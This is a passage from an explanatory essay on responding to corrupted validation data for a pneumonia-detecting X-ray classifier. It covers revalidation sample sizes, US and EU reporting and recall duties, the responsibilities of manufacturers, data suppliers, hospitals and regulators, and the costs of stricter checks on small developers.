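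This takes a lot of patients. Suppose the company replaces the classifier with one that truly catches 90% of pneumonia cases, and the lower confidence limit has to reach 85%. With 200 pneumonia patients, the new classifier has a slightly better than even chance of passing. With 400, its chance is about 86%, but at 10% prevalence the company would have to collect about 4,000 X-rays to find that many. Hospitals can't wait for that result before deciding whether to restrict the old product.

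Some patients may also need their old scans re-read. This won't help people who had pneumonia months ago, but it could help if the product looks for lung cancer. If the classifier had cleared 89,300 scans, re-reading them at two minutes each would take almost 3,000 hours. A hospital could start with the scans that scored just below the alert threshold, although this would miss any cancers that received a very low score.

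The company should notify hospitals as soon as it has good reason to doubt the score. The notice should list the affected versions and the unreliable figures, and recommend what to do in the meantime. A later notice can give the new results.

### Which steps are legal duties

US and EU device laws address dangerous products more directly than corrupted datasets. The table covers manufacturers.

| Step | United States | European Union |
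|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | A duty to keep validation records, but no specific duty to freeze a suspect dataset | A duty to keep technical documentation, usually for at least ten years after the last sale |
| List affected results and products | No separate duty, but hard to avoid when investigating a fault | No separate duty, but hard to avoid when investigating a fault |
| Suspend or restrict use | A duty to deal with products that don't meet requirements. The FDA can order a recall if serious harm is reasonably likely | A duty to correct, withdraw or recall a device that doesn't comply |
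| Revalidate | A duty when changing the design, where appropriate | A duty to keep the clinical evaluation up to date |
| Notify | A duty to report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, usually within 30 days, and corrections or removals that reduce a health risk within 10 working days | A duty to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days and sooner for deaths, and to tell users about safety corrections |

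According to the FDA's draft, the US reporting duties in Parts 803 and 806 of the device regulations apply regardless of any monitoring plan. But it isn't clear that a false score alone triggers them. Part 803 counts a failure to meet performance specifications as a malfunction, and those specifications include claims on the label. A classifier that catches 80% of cases when it is labeled as catching 85% has arguably malfunctioned. The manufacturer must then report the malfunction if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to death or serious injury, which a missed pneumonia can do.

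If the company corrects the label or withdraws the product to reduce a risk to health, Part 806 requires a separate report. If the company decides no report is needed, it should record why.

US hospitals have narrower duties. If a device may have caused or contributed to a death, they must report it to both the FDA and the manufacturer. They must normally report serious injuries to the manufacturer. They generally don't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. A hospital that discovers altered labels but no resulting injuries could therefore stay silent without breaking these rules, though its contract might require it to report the problem.

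### Dividing the responsibility

The manufacturer should carry most of the responsibility, because it chooses the data, controls access to it and makes the claims. Buying a dataset doesn't relieve it of its duties as the device's maker. It should keep the first hashes of the data, separate the people who tune the system from those who hold the labels, and record every correction.

Device rules place few direct duties on a company that only supplies data, so the manufacturer has to impose duties by contract. The contract should require the supplier to document the origin of each case, hash files before delivery, allow audits at the hospitals and warn promptly of any fault. The warning matters because a supplier may have sold the same 1,000 X-rays to five manufacturers, and it may be the only party that knows who all five are.

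Hospitals should ask where the validation data came from, test the product on their own patients and report problems. US hospitals will soon get less help from the rules for electronic health records. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that a rule taking effect on December 28, 2026 removes "source attribute" requirements for predictive tools. These currently require developers of certified record systems to provide information about such tools, including how they were tested. The rule also removes risk-management requirements. Commenters had warned that providers would need to check more for themselves, so a hospital that wants this information should require it in its contract.

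Regulators can compare submissions from many companies. If the FDA learned that one supplier had invented patients, it could search for other products tested on that supplier's data and warn the manufacturers. This would work only if companies identified their datasets precisely enough for the FDA to match them across submissions.

Regulators can't check the test data for products they never review. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) explains that in January 2026 the FDA expanded the range of decision-support software for doctors that doesn't count as a medical device. The FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. The new exemption doesn't cover the pneumonia classifier, because it excludes software that analyses medical images. For exempt software that recommends treatments based on written records, the hospital may be the only organisation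 besides the developer that checks the test data.

### Heavier checks on small developers

One argument for stricter checks on small developers is that a missed diagnosis does patients the same harm whatever the size of the company. Small companies may also be more exposed to error and tampering. One engineer may tune the model, hold the test labels and run the scoring code, and in a small validation set each altered label changes the score more.

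The main argument against outside evaluation is its cost. Suppose an outside organisation charges $100,000 to hold a test set and run the evaluation. That is 10% of annual revenue for a company earning $1 million and 0.1% for one earning $100 million. If small companies leave the market, hospitals lose products for rare diseases that large companies may not find profitable. Heavy checks could also delay improvements to products that already work.

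Some policymakers want lighter rules. Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) reports that FDA Commissioner Makary planned to eliminate at least half of the agency's software and digital health guidances and emphasised monitoring after sale. But monitoring is a poor substitute for protecting validation data because it can miss a product that was weak from the start.

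Hospitals that build their own models are a harder case. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues that regulators should neither treat them as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Unlike most companies, an academic centre can compare its test labels directly with its own patient records, but colleagues may be checking one another's work.

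The EU's AI Act lets small companies submit simplified technical documentation, but it doesn't exempt them from Articles 10 and 15. This seems sensible, since a company can do less paperwork without making its data less reliable.

The strictness of the checks should probably depend on what the product does. Every developer can afford to hash 1,000 X-rays, have a second person approve corrections and keep a copy of the manifest elsewhere. An independent test is easier to justify for a system that clears X-rays no doctor will read than for one that only changes the order in which a radiologist reads them. Public funding for shared, sealed test sets could spread the cost of independent tests, provided the organisation running them limits how often each company can take them.
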